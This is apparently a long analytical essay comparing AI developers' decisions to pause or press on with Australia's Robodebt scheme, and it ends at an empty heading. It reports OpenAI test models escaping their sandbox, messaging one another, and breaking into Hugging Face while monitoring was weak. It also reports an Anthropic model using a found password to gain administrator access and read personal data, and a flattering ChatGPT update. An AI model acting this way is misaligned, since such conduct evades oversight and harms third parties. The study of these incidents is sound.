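When OpenAI rolled back the HH update, it suffered some embarrassment, spent a few days on the work and lost whatever the update had added to daily use. It had an older version ready, owed users no refunds and didn't need anyone's permission. A welfare agency that withdraws a scheme has to replace the promised savings and may have to return money it has already collected. In Australia, the government took eight weeks to act on the Solicitor-General's opinion.

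Being able to withdraw a product or scheme cheaply makes it easier to stop, but also easier to launch something doubtful. Suppose that delaying a release would cost an organisation 10, and that there is a 0.3 chance that its testers are right and the flaw comes out. If withdrawing the product later would cost a company 5, its expected loss from launching is 1.5, less than the cost of delay, so it launches. If an agency faces the same 0.3 chance but unwinding its benefit scheme would cost 100, its expected loss is 30, more than the cost of delay, so it should wait.

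OpenAI's calculation leaves out harm that restoring an old version of ChatGPT can't reverse, such as harm from a decision someone made on the flattering version's advice. The people in charge also faced few consequences for the mistake. OpenAI blamed no individual in its account, and Turley was still running ChatGPT six months later.

The speed of the rollback also depended on how irritating users found HH. People who enjoy a chatbot's flattery may not complain at all, and in August 2025 they protested against the removal of GPT-4o. Someone who receives a false debt has an obvious reason to complain, although the agency can ignore such complaints for years, as happened with Robodebt.

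## OpenAI's escaped test models: staff warnings and a release schedule

Users noticed the flattering GPT-4o update almost at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Probably its worst failure of 2026 began in a test that users could not see. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

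Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that the immediate damage was limited and that many people called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI's staff had warned its executives months earlier.

### From the e-mails to the disclosure

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees e-mailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company then added no security measures, according to 杨's Chinese summary of the same report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

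The e-mails count as a warning because they were specific and reached people with the power to act. They concerned how OpenAI ran its tests, not a fault in any one model, and there is no sign that they predicted an escape. But they identified the key weakness, since OpenAI took a week to discover that its models had broken into another company.

Most of the later dates come from the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published on 26 August.

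| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees told executives that monitoring of the tests was inadequate | Executives pressed ahead to keep to the release schedule |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw a model exchanging messages with others and saw forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
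| 5–6 July | After an internal system failed, responders found that models had taken control of it | They took it offline, tightened access and told its supplier about the flaw |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Nobody noticed the escape or the intrusion | The tests continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
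| 19–21 July | A new alert led investigators to the connection with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

There may have been other signs. Outside researchers later found that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website over several weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and had cut off access to it. In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when the company had learned that its models were using such sites and why it had not disclosed this.

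OpenAI also brought in two outside organisations, METR (which evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research (which studies AI safety). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR praised the access it received, which included about 1,300 transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning. But the period begins on the day the tests resumed, so the review did not cover the decisions to carry on in May and June. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of those decisions. That account is more believable where it includes facts that embarrass the company, such as the advice on 27 June.

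OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other models in. It says its commercial products have protections that it had switched off for the tests. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its claim that the combination was rare is hard to reconcile with an OpenAI employee's remark, which Blumenthal quotes from Time, that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

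### How much the release schedule explains

The executives' reply is unusually direct evidence of schedule pressure because they gave the release date as their reason. In the Robodebt inquiries, investigators had to infer from costings and the make-up of the Senate why officials avoided legislation. In the decision rule, the time needed to add monitoring raised S, because delaying the tests would have delayed the models.

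The two employees also said that colleagues had been raising concerns about the tests for months, and that the company had ignored the concerns or acted on them very slowly. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told the newspaper that OpenAI looked like a lab that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than strengthening its infrastructure.

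OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its security faster. The newspaper saw the employees' messages, but the employees are the only source for the claim that nothing changed afterwards.

OpenAI also never meant to sell the prototype that did most of the damage, so no launch depended directly on its results. The release schedule could still have contributed, because the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol took the same kind of test in the same research environment. An executive who refused to slow testing, in order to keep a commercial model on schedule, left the prototype with the same weak monitoring.

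The release schedule also can't easily explain how OpenAI treated outsiders who reported two flaws in its software, because they didn't ask it to postpone a model. In July researchers at the security firm Hacktron showed that they could get into the company's internal messages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, at first called it regrettable that they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the flaw, but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a nonprofit, the Objective-See Foundation, reported a different flaw through OpenAI's official programme and heard nothing for a long time. The report reached the right engineers only after one of the foundation's analysts, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and an employee he knew.

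### Alarms that went to different people

Wardle's experience fits the second explanation, that warnings at OpenAI often failed to reach people who could act on them. One team had seen the models communicating in May, and the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June also knew about it. OpenAI repaired the damaged system on 5 and 6 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were deciding how to make it safe, but they did not realise that the models had been exchanging messages or why this mattered.

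OpenAI has since promised to centralise its incident response, which suggests that it accepts at least part of this explanation. But poor routing can't explain why executives didn't order better monitoring after reading the e-mails. They had a general warning that monitoring was weak, and staff further down had the specific evidence that would have made it convincing. If the executives had ordered better monitoring when they read the e-mails, the team that saw the May activity would probably have had a clearer place to report it. The earlier decision to hurry may therefore have caused some of the confusion in July.

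Confusion of this kind may also let senior people say truthfully that they didn't know, as with Robodebt's pilot results. Employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Stuckey made most of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. The company's report gives the roles of the people who handled the alerts but not their names.

### An alert that looked normal

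The third explanation is that the on-call staff misjudged the alert on 27 June. A company that tests how well its models can hack should expect hacking alarms, and similar incidents had apparently done no obvious harm before. No public evidence suggests that the staff were thinking about a launch date.

Even so, a small chance of escape could have justified a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such tests set off 100 alerts, that only one means models are getting out, and that an escape does 500 times as much harm as a pause. Staff who always let the test continue will be right 99 times, but the one escape will do five times as much harm as 100 pauses would have done. Yet staff learn from experience not to pause, because nearly every pause turns out to have been unnecessary.

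Misjudgement is a weaker excuse for restarting the tests on 7 July. By then responders knew that models had broken into an internal system and kept their access for more than a week. They had made a serious attempt at repair by closing the routes they knew about, but the models then got out through a flaw nobody had known about. The models had shown before the restart that they could find such flaws. OpenAI still resumed after two days, assuming they would not find another, while its leaders lacked part of the evidence.

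The schedule therefore best explains why monitoring was so thin. The decision of 27 June looks more like an honest mistake, and the restart on 7 July seems to have resulted from both misjudgement and poor routing. If so, delaying the launch could have prevented the intrusion only if OpenAI had used the time to improve monitoring.

### What stopping cost after the escape

Stopping on 27 June would have done little more to OpenAI than interrupt a test. By 23 July the company had shut down almost all work that used the prototype's family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype itself. It also had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure. In September, after new safeguards had failed to keep its latest models off the internet, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. Soon afterward it postponed its next release. Pusateri confirmed that OpenAI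 had slowed some research.

Hugging Face would have exposed the intrusion whatever OpenAI's employees did. It had reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, and announced it publicly three days before OpenAI's alert. By contrast, most people who received a false Robodebt notice had no specialists to trace the error to its source. In the decision rule, p was therefore far higher for OpenAI, once its models had attacked a technology company, than it had been for the Australian officials.

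Exposure also had a benefit for OpenAI, because the incident advertised how capable its models were. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the disclosure in July was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He added that the law on hacking by AI is unclear, since the offence normally requires someone to break in knowingly. A government gains no reputation for technical skill by wrongly billing half a million people, but some of the customers and investors who read about a frontier AI developer's dangerous model may be impressed by it, which lowers C for the developer.

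In a July statement to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said outside advisers and its Safety and Security Committee would take part in a thorough review. Blumenthal later asked in his letter when the committee had first learned of the breaches, whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations, and why the company had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite acknowledging that the model was harder to monitor. He set a deadline of 24 September for answers.

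### The argument over the preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the escape. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report and says the team still exists. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now handle particular subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says the leaders of this work all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

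The disagreement is partly about whether people who share a boss but work in separate groups still form a team. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain presumably has it if everyone reports to her, so the change could shorten the route from a specialist to someone with authority. But the incident had shown how easily evidence can fail to pass from one group to another. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

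OpenAI had also reorganised its safety work in 2024, when it disbanded a team that Jan Leike had helped lead and said others in the company would take over its work. Leike had just resigned, complaining that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes lacked computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes this as a pattern at technology companies, in which employees speak out and the company breaks up their team while declaring its work everyone's responsibility. The 2026 case fits this pattern only loosely, because there is no public evidence that the preparedness team had complained.

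### Three dismissals in October

Two days after the newspaper published its account of the ignored e-mails, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Neither OpenAI nor the three former employees have publicly connected the dismissals with the account of the e-mails.

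OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published details of what the researchers did.

The three gave different accounts of what the company had told them. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that a security guard then walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he said (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said he had heard that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's e-mail. She had once needed access to the inbox for recruitment,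 and said she had asked the IT department to remove that access, without success.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about models that would be harder to monitor. They say Wang opened the e-mail by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also say Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and kept his managers informed. They feared that their dismissal would frighten former colleagues, and that OpenAI might use it as an excuse to limit outside auditors.

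OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, which OpenAI gave to reporters, that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that the violations went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator. This suggests that their contact with the evaluator was part of the case against them, although the company had not linked the firings to METR when speaking to Fortune.

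Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute without the investigation's findings. An employer may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and a company that outsiders have just criticised for weak security can reasonably become stricter about confidential information. But if the rules were still changing during the investigation, as the three say, they were a poor basis for sudden dismissals. Even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, the dismissals may make remaining staff more cautious, because they can't tell which conversations with outsiders would get them fired.

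### Employees with somewhere else to go

AI researchers can usually leave more easily than the officials in the public cases. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at its rival Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI safety institute, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. Colleen Taylor, who warned her managers about Robodebt, worked for the only agency in Australia that ran the scheme, so no rival could have hired her to do the same work properly.

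A developer has more reason than a ministry to worry about alarming its staff, because they may take their skills to a competitor. Employees can also attract attention by leaving, as a researcher at Anthropic did after the Hugging Face incident. Some former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to give their views in a lawsuit against the company. Fortune reports that several of them also signed an open letter opposing its plans to restructure.

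OpenAI's record of resignations is nevertheless discouraging. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of future human-level AI remained. Two years later, the executives still put the schedule ahead of better monitoring. Each resignation also removed someone who might have objected internally. Kokotajlo now criticises OpenAI from a nonprofit he runs, but he can no longer see the company's internal alerts.

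Going to the press exposed warnings faster here than in the government cases. The employees' e-mails became public within months, whereas Sandra Palmen's memo took more than three years. But the newspaper published its story two months after the intrusion. An employee's worry that a company isn't watching its tests closely enough probably interests few reporters until a model escapes. The story may make executives answer the next such e-mail more carefully, since they now know it could become public.

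Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) quotes a letter in which current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that employees were among the few people able to hold AI companies to account. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements hindered them.

Employees seem to have more freedom when they speak together and in general terms. In July 2026, 1,224 people at frontier AI developers signed a letter asking for the ability to slow the most advanced research. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories. But the letter did not identify any particular test as unsafe. An employee who wants to warn outsiders about a specific test will usually need to reveal internal information, which an employer can treat as a breach of trust.

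## Anthropic: a promise to pause, rivals and a stock market listing

OpenAI's executives had put their release schedule ahead of better monitoring. Anthropic, a rival that makes the Claude models, had tried to rule out that kind of choice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework published in September 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic revised that promise in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in November. It had no budget target to meet and no minister to protect, so its decisions show fairly clearly how rivals and investors affect a company's willingness to pause.

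### A warning agreed in advance

In the policy, Anthropic listed capabilities it considered dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

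Anthropic was trying to decide in advance which warnings were serious enough to act on, when it didn't yet know which model it might have to hold back or how much money would depend on it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first version. The approach also worked at its first difficult step, in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards, including filters to block dangerous chemical and biological content. But Anthropic later described the cost of the third level as reasonable, so the policy had still not required it to accept a large loss by pausing.

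### Revising the promise before it became expensive

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from the more ambitious safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. If Anthropic falls short of the recommended safeguards, it no longer has to stop, but it must describe the gap in a public Risk Report, which it issues every three to six months. It also publishes a safety roadmap of "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than hard commitments.

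Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds were much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory trials might have helped, but they took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The second reason was political, because governments had begun to prioritise competitiveness and growth, and safety efforts had made little progress in Washington.

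The third reason was that one company might not be able to provide the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The vague thresholds are a weak reason for dropping the pause, since Anthropic could have kept the rule and treated doubtful cases as dangerous, as it said it had been doing. The third reason is much stronger, because under the old rule a safeguard that no company can build alone could have forced Anthropic to pause indefinitely while rivals carried on. Anthropic said it could have avoided this by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Loose definitions would also have been harder for outsiders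 to notice than the removal of the pause.

Still, the company kept its promise while that was easy and changed it before the harder requirements took effect. In 2023 it had left the later levels largely undefined, hoping that governments would be helping by the time it reached them. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions after 3.0, all within five months. Some may have been minor corrections, but when a company can rewrite its promise whenever it likes, the main thing stopping it is embarrassment.

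The Risk Reports partly make up for this. They raise p in the decision rule, because a company that publishes its own shortcomings has less chance of hiding them, and outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. The company can now carry on in public where the old promise was meant to make it stop.

### When a lone pause makes the world safer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives two main answers to people who want the company to stop: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a careful company near the front can pull the others towards better practices. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This condition is much less definite than a capability threshold, because only the company can judge whether it has been met.

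The first answer depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than whoever would replace it. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) supposed that things would go well 80% of the time if Anthropic developed AI quickly, but only 60% of the time if another company did. If Anthropic also has an even chance of building the first AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, the overall risk of disaster is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%. If Anthropic gives up for good, the risk rises to 40%.

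A temporary pause may still help. If Anthropic used the time to cut its own risk from 20% to 15%, the overall risk would fall as long as its chance of being first stayed above 40%. If the pause cut its risk only to 19%, that chance would have to stay above about 48%. A short pause that produces real safety work can therefore lower the overall risk even if nobody else pauses, but a long one that produces little can raise it.

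These results depend heavily on the assumption that rivals are twice as dangerous. If all developers are equally dangerous, Anthropic's falling behind does not reduce safety, and any pause that makes its own models safer helps. Every developer has an interest in believing it is the careful one, and they can't all be right. The calculation also leaves out Anthropic's effect on its rivals' speed. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also calls its idea of good safety "woefully inadequate".

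Amodei gives a more concrete account of how good practices spread. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. A lone pause could be more valuable if rivals copied it. But companies can also copy weaker rules. OpenAI's framework already allowed for that, and Anthropic's 2026 policy has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

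The argument about rivals is also much weaker when the flaw is in a company's own system. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and read somebody's personal information. If Anthropic stops such a test, no rival will carry out the same intrusion in its place. Similarly, if Australia had stopped Robodebt, no other agency would have sent out the false debts. Anthropic did pause some evaluations over the summer while it added safeguards, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

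### Leaving two months before the shares vested

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

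Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees could keep their shares only after six. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation, although he still held shares in OpenAI. His lack of a stake in Anthropic makes his sincerity easier to believe, but his forecast could still be wrong.

His resignation was also not a warning about a particular system. In Mills (2026), *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought colleagues were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped them justify pushing ahead.

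Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), publicly agreed with much of this. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

No minister in the public cases could have stayed in office after a senior official wrote that. At Anthropic, Hubinger's view was close to the chief executive's, so there was nothing to keep from him. The company's leaders therefore gain very little from deniability, at least about the general danger. They carried on anyway, which suggests that removing deniability has little effect when decision-makers openly accept a risk and believe that stopping would be worse.

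### Shareholders with little say

Some investors had wanted Amodei to talk less about AI destroying the world and more about how it would make money, according to *Anthropic CEO整天神神叨叨，投资人受不了了*, a Chinese report by 华尔街见闻. He reacted coolly to suggestions for maximising profit. The investors also found his caution close to paranoid. He reportedly wrote important memos by hand to keep them from hackers, and refused some trips abroad because he feared kidnapping.

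He could do so because the company's structure gives ordinary shareholders little power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. On other matters, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

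The columnist Parmy Olson complained in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to want Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. Limiting investors' say is mostly an advantage for someone worried about safety, but the same structure also prevents anyone outside a small group from insisting on a pause. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes experts as saying that the company has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thought the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

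Even without a shareholder vote, financial commitments can push Anthropic to carry on rather than pause. Mills reports that the company has committed to spending about $750 billion on computing and must pay some of that even if demand falls, although customers can cut their use fairly quickly. A missed payment could set off defaults elsewhere and endanger its access to computers. Anthropic already needs future revenue from better models to meet its commitments, much as an Australian budget relied on savings.

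Anthropic can nevertheless afford a short delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and cash on hand at $131 billion. If a six-week delay cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for those weeks, it would lose about $0.8 billion, or 0.6% of that cash. The main risk of stopping is therefore losing ground to rivals. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company expects to lose to them unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, which is the work that a serious slowdown would restrict.

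Pressure from the share price may also come from inside the company. Amodei reportedly worried that high pay was attracting recruits who cared more about money than the mission. Employees who own shares gain when the company keeps its lead, and they are also best placed to notice a flaw. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their own financial motive but not their staff's.

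### Did the warnings hurt the offering?

Anthropic warns in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also tells investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to control it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. One listed risk is that the whole insurance industry couldn't cover a catastrophic accident.

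A company selling shares has to warn buyers in its prospectus about what could go wrong, and a buyer who was warned will find it harder to sue when it does. The warning therefore helps protect the company from shareholder lawsuits even if it carries on without fixing anything. Shareholders who read the warning can sell their shares but, in Anthropic's case, can't order a pause.

Public warnings can harm the company that makes them. In *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action". It had already faced consequences for one refusal. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence department then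 labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a serious loss, but not how it would respond to a flaw, because the disagreement was over how the government could use a working product.

On the other hand, warnings may advertise how powerful a product is, as the Hugging Face incident did for OpenAI. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) called talk of an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". Sam Altman, however, called a stock market listing of OpenAI "ill-advised", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026).

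Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The warnings didn't prevent a successful sale. One offering isn't enough to tell whether they helped, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. Fast growth is the simpler explanation for the demand. Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down both the danger and how much Anthropic would pay for safety, so buyers had read a milder warning than Hubinger's.

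Others objected to the sale itself, as Combs (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

### Six weeks for the company, three days for the world

On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model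 that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Other research continues during the delay, and the later training run can presumably use its results. Lifland thought the model behind the estimate gave a slightly low figure.

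On this estimate, the world gains at most about 7% of the six weeks that Anthropic loses on the training run. That is little if the purpose is to slow AI down. The delay may do far more good if it prevents someone from stealing the weights, a benefit the estimate doesn't include.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, even though it sounds smaller, because it would apply repeatedly. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Under generous assumptions, Lifland expected a wait of that length to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

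One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be moving on to later stages of training as usual. Another replied that a fake pause would be so flagrantly deceptive that somebody inside would expose it. Anthropic has begun giving some outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so they may eventually be able to settle such doubts.

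Mowshowitz had concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting these evaluators. The delay proved him partly wrong. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the company would postpone the training further if necessary. Anthropic may have had less to lose by stopping by then, because OpenAI had slowed down too.

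Investors didn't visibly punish the decision. The shares had dropped below $83 within a week of the listing, but by 4 December they stood about 45% above that price, according to Fortune. Many other things move a share price, and four days is a short period to judge by. Even so, those days offer little evidence that the stock market was forcing Anthropic to hurry.

### Slowing down together

Most of what Amodei proposes requires other companies to slow down too. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He thought every developer should act as if that incident had happened to it. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. Common safety standards and limits on speed would require companies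 to agree with each other, which would in some cases be legally difficult without government support. They would later require an agreement with countries such as China.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July, had likewise sought an international effort backed by the US government. A joint slowdown would remove most of the disadvantage that Anthropic cites in stopping, because no company would fall behind its rivals. It would also reduce the risk that a careful company would stop while a careless one continued.

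Lifland wants to go much further, pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the November plan from the other side as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race, but it calls for stronger public control over the companies instead of relying on them to police themselves.

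Amodei's September essay gives the critics some support. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down equally, the leading companies keep their lead. A company with $131 billion can also pay for evaluators and audits more easily than a newcomer can.

But parts of the November plan would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. The plan would let governments block frontier models, leave states free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and keep companies liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. The waiting period would also apply most often to the leading company, because it begins only when a company trains a significantly more capable model.

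## Two decisions to hold back: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Australia's jobseeker penalties

On 7 August 2026, more than three months before Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, an unreleased model, because tests suggested that it might be able to carry out dangerous cyberattacks without human help. Australia's employment department had made a similar decision in July 2024, when it stopped cancelling some unemployed people's benefits after lawyers warned that the cancellations might be unlawful. No court had ordered either decision.

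### A danger level defined before any model reached it

OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI can release a model rated High once adequate safeguards are in place. A model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development, because it could do serious damage before anyone outside the company used it. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the revision loosened the release rules, which had set the limit at medium.

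A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them, with no human involved. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that a single person could use such a model to hack military or industrial systems, or that someone could use it against OpenAI's own.

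OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards and security controls the model would need. As of April 2025, it had not specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, noted that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

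The clause that lets OpenAI loosen its limits after a rival's release applies only if OpenAI confirms what the rival has done, judges that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more cautious than the rival. OpenAI did not rely on this clause to release Astra.

### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

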